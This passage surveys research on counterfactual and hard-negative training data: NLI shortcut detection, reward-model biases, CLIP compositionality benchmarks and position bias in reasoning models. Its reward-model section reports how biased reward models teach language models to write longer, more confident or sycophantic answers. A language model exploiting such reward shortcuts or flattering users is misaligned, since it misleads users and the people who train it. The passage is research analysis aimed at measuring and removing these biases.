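Synonym replacement also makes one copy per seed, so extra text alone does not explain the gains. But a copy with a few synonyms contains little new language. Wen and colleagues did not try the obvious comparison, which was to add another 20,000 of the many ordinary SNLI pairs available. The lead of machine-written counterfactuals over human edits is also hard to interpret, because Kaushik and colleagues' set of edited pairs is much smaller. As with human edits, the stronger RoBERTa models gained less than the BERT models.

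In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) choose which words to keep instead of which to change. Their program uses ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts, to find the words in a film review that name things, such as "film", "talents" and "source material". A version of GPT-2 trained only on positive or only on negative sentences then writes a new sentence that must include those words. In one variant, the model continues from the longest neutral-sounding opening of the original sentence.

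One original review calls a Wuthering Heights film "so watered down from the source material". In the positive version, the film takes "the talents of the source material" and makes them its own, which an editor told to make small changes would not have written.

Howard and colleagues also compared training sets of equal size. They trained each RoBERTa model on 8,173 sentences, either all ordinary or including 2,203 counterfactuals, and averaged the results over 30 runs.

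| Training data | IMDb | IMDb contrast sets | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 93.2% | 86.9% | 77.9% | 94.7% | 90.4% |
| With generated counterfactuals | 92.9% | 90.0% | 78.7% | 94.8% | 91.9% |
| With human counterfactuals | 93.1% | 92.8% | 80.3% | 94.5% | 91.9% |

Training on the generated sentences raised accuracy by three points on contrast sets and by up to 1.5 points on the outside tests. Some of this gain may come from GPT-2, because its positive and negative versions were trained on film reviews that the ordinary model's training data did not include. Generating more counterfactuals kept raising accuracy on the contrast sets, but accuracy on Amazon levelled off, much as it had with human edits.

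When Howard and colleagues checked 50 of these counterfactuals by hand, only about half had changed the sentiment. If that rate holds, roughly 13% of the mixed training set had a doubtful label. The model still improved, but the doubtful labels may well have limited the gain.

### Labels for what a generator writes

Some generators edit a sentence without a target label. Polyjuice, a widely used one, can negate, insert, delete, shuffle or rephrase on request, but whether the label changes depends on the sentence. Inserting "supposed to be" into "This movie is great" removes the praise, while many other insertions leave the label unchanged.

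Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, trained a second classifier to supply the missing labels. It takes the original sentence, its label and the edited sentence, and predicts the edited sentence's label. Including the original makes the task easier because the classifier only has to predict the effect of the edit. The full version also takes the first classifier's predictions for both sentences, so it can learn where that classifier makes mistakes. After training on 100 edits labelled by people, the second classifier labelled the other 900.

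The system can also ask Polyjuice for more edits of the kind about which the second classifier is least certain. These are the error rates on six sentiment tests from other sources:

| Edited sentences in training | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon | Twitter | IMDb contrast sets | IMDb human edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 15.2% | 7.8% | 13.5% |
| Labelled by the first classifier | 9.3% | 15.8% | 20.5% | 15.5% | 8.1% | 13.8% |
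| Labelled by the pairwise classifier | 7.2% | 13.1% | 17.2% | 13.6% | 6.0% | 10.3% |
| The same, with edits chosen for uncertainty | 7.2% | 10.4% | 12.9% | 11.9% | 5.5% | 9.9% |

The abstract gives the reduction in errors as 14% to 21%, but the error rates in the table imply 22% to 36%. The middle rows are the most informative because they use the same number of edits and differ only in the labels. Letting the original classifier label the edits brought no improvement, presumably because it repeated its own mistakes. Balashankar and colleagues did not compare their method with adding 1,000 ordinary sentences, so some of the gain could come from extra data.

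They tested how far the gains extend to new kinds of edit by removing one of Polyjuice's eight types at a time from the whole process. On negation, the error rate was 19.1% without augmentation, 2.2% with all types and 11.2% when negation was missing from training. For inserted phrases, the figures were 17.5%, 2.0% and 5.0%. Across the eight types, the model kept between 31% and 81% of the improvement on a type it had never seen. That is better than the results from the narrowest human edits in Joshi and He's experiments, though the tasks differ and all eight types come from the same generator.

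### From suspect word pairs to new premises

Newer language models can follow instructions such as "change this premise so that the hypothesis becomes false", so producing counterfactuals is easy to automate. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* does this for SNLI in three steps.

It starts by scoring every pair of neighbouring words w in the hypotheses for each label l:

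score(w, l) = log(count of w with l) × log(P(l | w) / P(l)).

The first factor, the logarithm of the word pair's count, gives frequent pairs more weight but limits the effect of frequency. The second measures how much more common the label is when the pair is present. "Nobody is" scores 8.3 for contradiction because it occurs 1,784 times, always with that label. "In the" occurs 33,127 times but scores about 2.2, because only 42% of those hypotheses are contradictions. If the score used the raw count instead of its logarithm, "in the" would come first.

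GPT-5-mini then rewrites the premises of examples with the top 20 word pairs, leaving the hypotheses unchanged. The rewrites turn entailments into contradictions, contradictions into entailments, and neutral examples into one or the other. Two judges, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, must both accept each rewrite. This produced 14,631 new training pairs.

The last step is to further train ELECTRA-Small, which has already been trained on all of SNLI. Each of the three passes uses the new pairs, their seeds and an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs, redrawn for each pass. The altered test set contains 468 seeds and their 468 rewritten versions.

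| Training | Original test | Altered test | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Further training on new pairs and seeds | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| The same, plus fresh ordinary pairs | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

Mixing in ordinary pairs therefore preserved most of the accuracy on the original test without lowering it on the altered one. Before the further training, the model got exactly one version right in about 36% of the item pairs and neither right in only 0.3%. Afterwards, it still got only one version right in about 19% of pairs.

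The table can't show whether the model became more robust in general. There is no outside test, and no control model was trained further on ordinary pairs alone. The same language model wrote both the altered test and the training examples, and it built them around many of the same word pairs.

The rewriting rule also introduces a new pattern because it never produces a neutral pair. Only a sixth of the new pairs and their seeds are neutral, as in the altered test, compared with a third of SNLI. A model can therefore score higher on the altered test just by answering "neutral" less often. This may also explain part of the five-point loss on the original test, which the study attributes entirely to forgetting.

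The judges' instructions may also cause problems. Judges must assume that any person, animal or object not mentioned in the premise is absent from the scene. Under that rule, the premise "A man walks in the park" contradicts the hypothesis "A man walks with his dog", although many people would call the hypothesis neutral.

### Checking that a model uses the shortcut

A word pair that predicts the label in a dataset may have no effect on a given model, so in *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava use edits to test for an effect before they try to fix anything.

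Ravuru and Srivastava showed GPT-4o batches of MNLI examples without labels and asked it for superficial patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. These patterns can capture more than single words. One is true when the hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise, and another when the two share more than half of their words. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns for 5,000 examples, and 172 remained after duplicates and faulty code were removed. Of those that predicted a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part, they kept the ten best.

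For each of the ten patterns, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, labels the rewritten examples without seeing the expected answer. If BERT gives the label associated with the pattern a clearly lower probability after the rewrite, the pattern counts as a shortcut that BERT uses. For instance, removing a negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.9 points on average.

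BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Neither seemed to use the pattern with "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. This pattern was the most predictive in the data, with odds of contradiction ten times as high when it was present. Removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points, nearly as much as removing a negation, but the test had only 27 edited examples and probably just lacked the data to reach significance. Ravuru and Srivastava instead take the result as proof that a strong correlation need not affect a model.

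Writing and checking the edits cost about $7, or less than two cents each, while Kaushik and colleagues paid workers 65 cents per edit. A human reviewer found that the label still applied in 45 of 50 inference edits and 49 of 50 edits to online comments. The errors were mostly subtle shifts to "neutral". However, a rewrite often removes several patterns at once and changes other wording too, so the measured effect may be larger than that of the pattern being tested.

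Ravuru and Srivastava keep these edits out of training, partly because Joshi and He had found that edited data can introduce patterns of its own. Their most successful remedy on HANS trains the main model together with a simple one that sees only the confirmed patterns, leaving the main model to learn what the patterns can't predict. It also gives more weight to examples in which a pattern and its usual label don't occur together. The last three columns cover only the non-entailed HANS items.

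| Model and training | HANS, all items | Rearranged words | Copied stretch | Copied clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 52.4% | 9.5% | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| BERT, reweighted | 65.0% | 55.5% | 19.3% | 34.7% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 74.5% | 80.5% | 30.2% | 40.7% |
| RoBERTa, reweighted | 78.6% | 90.2% | 39.8% | 55.2% |

No examples were added, so extra data cannot explain the gain. Some of it came by sacrificing accuracy on the entailed items. The overall scores imply that BERT's accuracy on those items fell from about 99% to 93%, although Ravuru and Srivastava report that it was above 97%. BERT lost at most 1.2 points on MNLI itself and stayed at 80% on SNLI, an outside test without HANS's trick sentences.

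They used the held-out edits as an altered test for some of their other remedies. With these remedies, removing a confirmed pattern changed BERT's probabilities 52% to 62% less than before. They did not report this result for the remedy that did best on HANS.

The method also worked on online comments, where models tend to label a comment toxic because it mentions a group such as Muslims or gay people. The automatically found patterns covered six of the eight groups that human annotators had marked. Retraining BERT's last layer on data balanced by these patterns raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups.

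### Rewriting without choosing

Identifying a model's shortcuts before choosing edits is worthwhile only if targeted edits beat untargeted ones. In a text experiment, Alavi trained on MNLI with 12 families of label-preserving rewrites and tested on HANS. Using all 12 gave 64.7%, compared with 59.0% for ordinary training. Three methods of selecting the useful families gave between 62.3% and 62.8%. The method that looks for shortcuts in the model's mistakes confirmed only stylistic features, which HANS does not test.

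A two-point lead is small for HANS. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, BERT's score had a standard deviation between runs of 1.7 points after ordinary training and 4.4 after their best remedy. Still, there is no evidence here that selection helped. When rewrites cost a cent or two, it may be simpler to generate every available kind and focus on removing the bad ones.

### Reward models

The same ideas now apply to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers where people preferred one to the other. If the preferred answers are often longer, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, and the language model will then learn to write longer answers.

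Ravuru and Srivastava searched RewardBench 2, a preference benchmark, for such patterns. In its maths questions, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" multiplied the odds that an answer was the preferred one by 23. In its safety questions, apologetic words multiplied those odds by 25. The second pattern is only partly a shortcut, since refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request. In another part of the benchmark, answers of more than 300 words had about six times the odds of being rejected, so the direction of the length cue varies.

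*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) breaks such cues by adding training pairs that contain answers borrowed from other questions. In these pairs, an answer to the question counts as better than a borrowed one, however long or well formatted the borrowed one is, and two borrowed answers count as a tie. Length and format therefore don't predict the winner there, and the reward model has to rely on whether an answer fits its question. Accuracy on the original RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. But the borrowed answers are very easy to reject, so the model learns little from them about telling a good answer from a slightly worse one.

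*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method for training reward models. A language model lists the qualities that a good answer to the question needs, such as accuracy, and rewrites answers to improve or damage one quality at a time. Pairing each original with its rewrite teaches the reward model to respond to real differences in quality. Other pairs differ mainly in irrelevant ways and are labeled as ties. Nobody has to name the shortcuts in advance, but the method depends on the language model listing the right qualities. Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%.

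Biases remain common in widely used reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) audited five, including the leader on RewardBench 2, but did not test RRM or Crome. To test for length bias, it paired wrong answers to maths questions with correct answers of about 170 words, then with wordier versions of about 480 words. An older model scored the correct answer higher than the wrong one much more often when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer models, trained on data that people had curated to remove the preference for length, did so less often when it was wordy, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

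All five models also favoured confident wording. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average, and they preferred a wrong answer without a hedge to the same answer with one. The audit also found sycophancy (a preference for answers that agree with the user) and sensitivity to answer order and to the writing style of particular language models.

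Fein and colleagues used matched pairs for a repair that needs no retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activations over the hedged answers and over the direct ones, took the difference as a direction p of length 1, and removed that direction from each new activation h:

h_new = h − (p · h) p.

This reduced the biases for length, confident wording and answer order without noticeably lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. Sycophancy and the preference for certain models' styles were harder to remove, apparently because no single direction captures them.

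## Shuffled captions as wrong answers for image-text models

Models that match images with captions usually train on wrong captions that describe quite different scenes. These are as easy to reject as RRM's borrowed answers, so since 2022 researchers have trained such models on harder wrong captions, made by shuffling or editing the right ones. Test scores rose a great deal, but later audits found that much of the gain came from new cues.

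### How a model can ignore word order

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million captioned images from the web, is the best-known of these models. One network turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and another turns a caption into a vector of the same length. The matching score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Each training step takes a batch of images with their captions and raises the scores of the correct pairs relative to all the other pairings in the batch.

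Suppose a batch contains a photo of a horse eating grass, and the other captions are about buses and birthday cakes. The word "horse" is then enough to find the right caption. The batch almost certainly doesn't contain "the grass is eating the horse", so a model can match the photo to its caption without learning word order.

In *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested how well models match images to captions without word order. Each model had to find the captions for 5,000 images from COCO, a collection of captioned photos of everyday scenes. CLIP's first choice was right for 50% of the images with normal captions and for 34% after the researchers shuffled all the words in every caption. For BLIP, a similar model, the figures were 81% and 69%. The researchers call such losses marginal, which understates the loss for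 CLIP, though it still made about two thirds as many correct choices as before.

Their benchmark, ARO (Attribution, Relation, and Order), offers wrong captions that use the right words. Such captions are hard negatives, meaning slightly changed captions that no longer fit the image. The relation test has 23,937 items like "the horse is eating the grass" against "the grass is eating the horse". The attribute test has 28,748 items like "the crouched cat and the open door" against "the open cat and the crouched door". In the two word-order tests, a model has to pick the original caption from among four shuffled versions:

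| What changes | "remarkable scene with a blue ball behind a green chair" becomes |
|---|---|
| The nouns and adjectives trade places | "green ball with a remarkable chair behind a blue scene" |
| All the other words trade places | "remarkable scene behind a blue ball with a green chair" |
| Groups of three words trade places | "a green chair remarkable scene with a blue ball behind" |
| The words move within each group of three | "scene with remarkable a ball blue a green behind chair" |

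CLIP scored 59% on relations and 62% on attributes, where random guessing would score 50%. BLIP assigned a probability of 81% to the caption "the grass is eating the horse" for a photo of a horse eating grass.

### NegCLIP

Yuksekgonul and colleagues' remedy, NegCLIP, adds hard negatives to the batch. A program swaps two nouns, adjectives, adverbs, verb phrases or noun phrases in each caption, so that the zebra eats the grass and the horse drinks the water instead of the other way round. Let sᵢⱼ be the score of image i with caption j, multiplied by a scaling factor that the model learns, and let tᵢⱼ be the score of image i with the shuffled version of caption j. For image i, the loss is

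−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ) / (Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) + Σⱼ exp(tᵢⱼ)) ].

Without the second sum, this is CLIP's ordinary loss for matching an image to a caption. The other half of the loss, which matches captions to images, leaves out the shuffled captions because they have no matching image.

If the shuffled captions keep the same words and the model ignores word order, each tᵢⱼ equals sᵢⱼ. The denominator then doubles, which adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the loss. Better recognition of horses and grass can't remove this penalty, because the model has to tell shuffled captions from real ones. It can do so by checking the caption against the image, but it can also lower the loss by detecting odd wording, as with other scrambled wrong options.

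Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO (that is, trained it further) with and without the hard negatives:

| Test | Guessing | CLIP | Ordinary fine-tuning | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 50% | 59% | 63% | 81% |
| Attributes | 50% | 62% | 65% | 71% |
| Word order, COCO | 20% | 46% | 36% | 86% |
| Word order, Flickr30k | 20% | 59% | 50% | 91% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made CLIP worse at recognising the correct word order, as expected if its training doesn't reward using word order. The large gains in the last column therefore can't come from extra training on COCO. However, NegCLIP's batches also contained images chosen for their similarity to each other, so the shuffled captions may not account for all of the gains. The researchers also trained each model only once.

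The scores for individual relations suggest that NegCLIP could often answer without the image. It was right on 99% of the items with "wearing" and 98% of those with "riding", where the swapped caption is usually absurd. On "to the left of" and "to the right of", where either order is plausible, it scored 50%, the same as guessing. These two relations make up nearly two thirds of the items, but they hardly affect the 81% average, which weights all 48 relations equally. On "behind", NegCLIP scored 29%, compared with CLIP's 56%, so it seems to have learned to prefer one order of the objects regardless of the image.

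### SugarCrepe: a test without the odd sentences

*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested the suspicion with two models that never see the image. One rates how plausible a sentence is, and the other rates its grammar. Picking whichever caption one of these models rated higher beat all 17 versions of CLIP on nine of ten existing tests. The hard negatives in those tests came from fixed rules, which produce sentences such as "Olives and grape inside a plate".

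A new test built from COCO uses hard negatives written by ChatGPT, which was told to keep them sensible and grammatical. ChatGPT replaced a word in the original caption, swapped two, or added a detail. People then removed captions that still fitted the image, as can happen when "child" becomes "girl".

The third step balanced the remaining items. For each item, the researchers calculated how much more plausible and how much more grammatical the right caption was than the wrong one. They sorted the items into a grid by these two differences and paired each cell with the one where both differences had the opposite sign. If 500 items had a right caption that was a little better on both counts, and 120 had one that was worse by the same amounts, they would keep all 120 and a random 120 of the 500.

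Both blind models score about 50% on the remaining 7,512 items. This follows from how the researchers selected the items, so it doesn't rule out textual cues that neither model detects. They excluded shuffled sentences, which are almost never fluent, and negated ones, where the word "not" reveals the answer.

Hsieh and colleagues then compared models on SugarCrepe and on an old-style test that they had also made from COCO. In each case, the model chose between two captions:

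| Fine-tuning on COCO | Old: replaced | Old: swapped | Old: negated | SugarCrepe: replaced | SugarCrepe: swapped | SugarCrepe: added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP) | 75.7 | 71.6 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 63.3 | 75.1 |
| Ordinary captions | 77.1 | 68.8 | 61.2 | 84.8 | 70.8 | 85.6 |
| NegCLIP, as released | 85.7 | 94.4 | 83.5 | 85.4 | 75.3 | 87.3 |
| With replaced words | 94.5 | 90.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 | 74.9 | 90.2 |
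| With negations | 77.2 | 68.9 | 99.5 | 85.0 | 70.3 | 85.8 |

On swapped captions, NegCLIP's lead over ordinary fine-tuning shrank from about 26 points on the old test to 4.5 on SugarCrepe. Its lead over the original CLIP was 12 points, but more than half of that came from ordinary fine-tuning. For replaced words and added details, ordinary fine-tuning accounted for more than 85% of the improvement. People scored about 99%.

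The model trained on negated captions learned a new shortcut and nothing else that these tests measure. It rejected 99.5% of the negated captions, but on every other test in the table it scored within a point of the model with ordinary fine-tuning. The cue resembles the one in SNLI, except that here the researchers put it into the training data themselves.

Training on replaced words worked better, with gains of 3.5 to 4.6 points over ordinary fine-tuning on all three parts of SugarCrepe, including two kinds of edit that the model hadn't trained on. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that earlier work hugely overestimated the benefit of hard negatives. The table supports them, but a small benefit remained after the odd sentences were removed.

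### Changes that leave the caption right

SugarCrepe still contained only changes that make a caption wrong. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) added hard positives, which are slightly changed captions that still fit the image. For "the crouched cat and the open door", the hard positive is "the open door and the crouched cat". For "cutting board next to pan", the hard positive is "cutting board near pan" and the hard negative is "cutting board far from pan".

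Each of the 56,191 images then has two right captions and one wrong one, and a model has to score both right captions above the wrong one. With this stricter rule, accuracy fell by 12.9 points on average for CLIP and by up to 38.7 points for models trained on hard negatives, while people scored 99%.

These drops need a baseline because a third caption also makes guessing harder. Random scores would satisfy the old rule 50% of the time and the new one 33.3% of the time, a drop of 16.7 points. CLIP's drop is smaller than that, so it isn't evidence of a special problem with hard positives. DAC-LLM, whose training combined hard negatives with machine-written descriptions of the images, dropped 38.7 points, which is well above the baseline.

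Kamath and colleagues also report how often a model puts the wrong caption between the two right ones. This makes it possible to work out which of the right captions the model rejected. For replaced words, the results are:

| Model | Original beats wrong caption | Both right captions beat it | Only the original does | Only the hard positive does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
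| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 14.9% | 8.3% |
| NegCLIP | 68.6% | 52.1% | 16.6% | 4.9% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 48.9% | 38.7% | 1.4% |
| Kamath and colleagues, hard negatives only | 73.9% | 55.7% | 18.2% | 2.8% |
| Kamath and colleagues, both kinds | 69.0% | 58.0% | 11.0% | 5.9% |

DAC-LLM scores 26 points higher than CLIP under the old rule but only two points higher under the new one. When its results for the two correct captions differ, they almost always favor the original.

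Kamath and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which every changed caption was wrong. A model could therefore reduce the loss by detecting that the text had been changed, without learning which changes matter. DAC-LLM's average scores fit this explanation, since it rated the synonyms slightly below the wrong captions (0.131 against 0.134). Some substitutes, such as "chestnut" for "brown", are unusual words, which could also explain the result, but CLIP shows a much weaker preference for the original when given the same words.

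The explanation fits swapped phrases less well. NegCLIP ranked only the original above the wrong caption in 14.2% of cases, and only the hard positive in 12.2%. These rates are close, probably because "the open door and the crouched cat" reads as naturally as the original, so nothing marks it as edited. NegCLIP also kept 7 points of its 10-point lead over CLIP on these items under the stricter rule.

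Kamath and colleagues also argue that training on one kind of change makes models oversensitive to the other, but their evidence for this is weak. Models trained on replaced words ranked the wrong caption between the two right ones for 23.2% of the swap items on average, compared with 21.7% for CLIP. Models trained on swaps did this less often than CLIP on the replacement items.

### Training on both kinds

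The fix was to train on hard positives as well as hard negatives. Llama 2 wrote one hard positive for each of 591,753 COCO captions, and a program made one hard negative for each. Under the stricter rule, CLIP fine-tuned on both kinds scored 58.0% on replacements and 61.1% on swaps, compared with 55.7% and 60.5% when fine-tuned on hard negatives alone. Its errors were also more evenly divided between the two right captions. Accuracy on the old replacement test fell by about five points, as one would expect if some of that score had come from spotting edits.

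The improvement is real but small compared with the human scores of 97% and 100%. Training on hard positives alone did not solve the problem either. The resulting model scored 58.5% on the old replacement test, below the original CLIP, presumably because it had learned that changes to a caption never matter.

Training a model to accept one kind of harmless change didn't carry over to the other. A model trained only on swaps, with both hard negatives and hard positives, scored 61.9% on swaps but 51.6% on replacements. An earlier model trained on swapped hard negatives alone had scored 50.4% on replacements, so adding swapped positives hardly helped there. A model trained only on replacements scored 59.0% on replacements and 55.6% on swaps. This resembles the narrow gains that Joshi and He found with edited inference pairs.

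### Newer methods on unfamiliar tests

SugarCrepe++ (2024) extends the idea of hard positives to SugarCrepe by adding a second right caption in quite different words. "The cat is being chased by a dog", for instance, means the same as "The dog is chasing a cat". Again, both must score above the wrong caption, and random scores would succeed a third of the time. Peleg, Singh and Hein (2025), in *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning*, compared several models on both tests:

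| Model | SugarCrepe: replaced | SugarCrepe++: replaced | SugarCrepe: swapped | SugarCrepe++: swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 80.0 | 69.5 | 62.7 | 45.7 |
| NegCLIP | 85.4 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 56.4 |
| DAC-LLM | 89.4 | 53.7 | 74.6 | 32.2 |
| CLIC, trained on COCO | 83.8 | 73.5 | 69.3 | 52.9 |
| CLIC, trained on RedCaps | 84.8 | 76.0 | 72.6 | 61.5 |

DAC-LLM has the highest SugarCrepe score for replaced words, but on SugarCrepe++ it scores well below the original CLIP and does no better than guessing on swaps. So a model can do well on a test with fluent hard negatives and still fail to recognise a paraphrase.

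Peleg and colleagues' own method, CLIC, puts two unrelated images side by side and joins their captions. It swaps a word between the two captions to make a hard negative, and reverses the order of the two sentences to make a hard positive. Further sentences about the images provide two more correct captions. When Peleg and colleagues added these parts one at a time, the hard negative improved scores on SugarCrepe but not on SugarCrepe++. The extra correct captions, together with a penalty for treating reordered sentences differently, improved scores on SugarCrepe++. These results agree with Kamath and colleagues' diagnosis.

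The RedCaps version is the fairer evidence, because SugarCrepe++ uses COCO images and RedCaps is a separate source. When both methods use COCO, CLIC and NegCLIP have about the same average across the two SugarCrepe++ columns. CLIC also improves CLIPS, a newer relative of CLIP and a stronger starting model, from 79.3% to 84.9% on replacements and from 60.6% to 75.1% on swaps.

*Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions* (2025) reports average SugarCrepe++ scores of 60.0% for CLIP, 55.7% for CE-CLIP, which relies on hard negatives, and 69.8% for its own READ-CLIP. In *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026), a model trained without hard negatives came within 0.8 points of DAC-LLM on SugarCrepe, with much less training data, and did consistently well on SugarCrepe++. Hard negatives may therefore be unnecessary even for the kind of test on which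 they were designed to improve scores.

Better-written hard negatives solve only part of the problem. *Decoupled Global-Local Alignment for Improving Compositional Understanding* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.1 to write about two million of them, and trained its model, DeGLA, with a penalty for moving away from a slowly changing copy of itself. DeGLA scored 81.9% on SugarCrepe's swaps, compared with 75.4% for NegCLIP. The penalty also helped preserve its general ability to classify images. Across 11 ordinary datasets, DeGLA averaged 58.7%, compared with 61.0% for CLIP and 45.7% for CE-CLIP.

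A different kind of error reverses the ranking of DeGLA and NegCLIP. In *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) add one wrong detail to a short, correct description, so that a photo of a dog gets the caption "a dog on a skateboard". A model should score the shorter caption higher. CLIP did so only 34.0% of the time, DeGLA 46.2% and NegCLIP 53.8%, where chance is 50%.

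Kargi and colleagues' own model, CS-CLIP, reached 76.4%. It splits each caption into small parts, such as "brown horse" or "horse near barn", and learns to score each part above a slightly altered version of it, so its training is much closer to this test than the other models' training is. It scored 67.2% when the test details came from a different language model and 66.2% when the images came from a different source. On those images it was just behind FSC-CLIP, which had trained on images from the same source.

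CS-CLIP's results on 16 other tests of word order, attributes and relations were more modest. It averaged 57.8%, compared with 52.8% for ordinary fine-tuning and 55.3% for NegCLIP. A model given the same altered parts in the form of whole wrong captions averaged 56.8%, so splitting the captions added one point.

The older methods all failed a test with computer-generated scenes. In *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026) rendered pairs of almost identical scenes in which two objects swap a property such as colour, and gave each scene a caption. A pair counts as correct only if the model picks the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. CLIP got 1.4% of the pairs right, NegCLIP 1.8% and FSC-CLIP 1.2%. Random scores would get one pair in six right, but a model that can't tell the two captions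 apart tends to choose the same one for both images, so it fails the pair.

The difference between the artificial scenes and the photos these models were trained on can't fully explain the results. When Miranda and colleagues cut the images into pieces and compared each piece with a phrase such as "red sphere", the unchanged CLIP got 76.5% of the colour pairs right, but only 4.7% of the size pairs. They argue that the main obstacle is comparing one vector for the whole image with one for the whole caption, which loses information about which property belongs to which object.

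They then trained a small network to compare parts of the image with individual words, leaving CLIP itself unchanged. This raised the score to 15.1%, still slightly below chance. With a newer model in place of CLIP, the score rose to 30.0%. Both results came from training on ordinary COCO captions. When the training data included hard negatives, the scores were lower, at 13.2% and 24.0%, even though the same data had raised CLIP's score from 45.7% to 61.3% on a test made from COCO photos. Miranda and colleagues suspect that noisy, machine-made negatives encourage new shortcuts.

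Models that generate text do far better than CLIP on Winoground, a set of 400 hand-written items scored in the same all-or-nothing way. In Peleg and colleagues' comparison, CLIP got 8.7% of the items right, NegCLIP 8.0% and the best version of CLIPS 15.2%. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) cites 54.8% for a text-generating model trained to prefer right captions over hard negatives. Its own method, which gives a model a structured description of the scene when it answers, reached 66.0% without retraining, though part of that lead may come from a stronger base model.

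## Reordered and perturbed problems for reasoning models

Reasoning models, also called thinking models, write out long reasoning before they answer. Developers usually train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and the attempts that reach the right answer are reinforced. These models have more opportunity than BERT or CLIP to detect that two versions of a problem are equivalent, so training on altered problems may help them less.

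### How much position still matters

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested models on MMLU, which has four-option questions from 57 subjects. They put the right answer first in every question, then second, then third, then fourth. A model that answers by content alone should score the same each time. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each model's scores at its best and worst positions. None of the models was in thinking mode.

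| Model | English, direct answer | English, direct answer after five examples | English, chain-of-thought | Chinese, chain-of-thought | Arabic, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 |
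| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that position bias is strong in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and outside English, and that it is weaker in larger models. The trend with size is uneven, though, as Qwen3-235B had a larger gap than Qwen3-8B when answering directly. Chain-of-thought prompting has a clearer effect, at least in English, where it kept every model's gap to about five points or less.

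The smallest gaps may be due to chance. Outside English, each position had only 1,425 questions. At 80% accuracy, the best and worst of four independent runs of that size would typically differ by about two points.

The claim that thinking models are nearly immune to position bias is based on DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4. Thinking mode made V3.2's scores almost even across positions. V4 had little bias even without thinking, and thinking slightly lowered its score. The LSAT study described earlier supports the claim for other strong reasoning models, but GPT-5.2's 20.8-point gap in Chinese is a reason not to extend it to frontier models in general.

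Thinking may reduce models' reliance on position mainly by making them more accurate. In another experiment, where one of 20 documents contained the answer, Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which V3.2 did better with thinking than without. In two thirds of them, V3.2 without thinking had failed to reconcile conflicting documents or had missed the most relevant one.

A model's bias towards one answer position is not necessarily learned from the benchmark, since MMLU spreads its right answers evenly over the four positions. Evaluators can also handle this bias without training. *SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) uses prompts with no content to estimate which positions a model tends to pick, then places the right answers more often in the positions it picks less. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, scored 67.0% on MMLU with the usual placement and 53.3% with the right answers only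 in the positions it picks least.

### Altered competition problems

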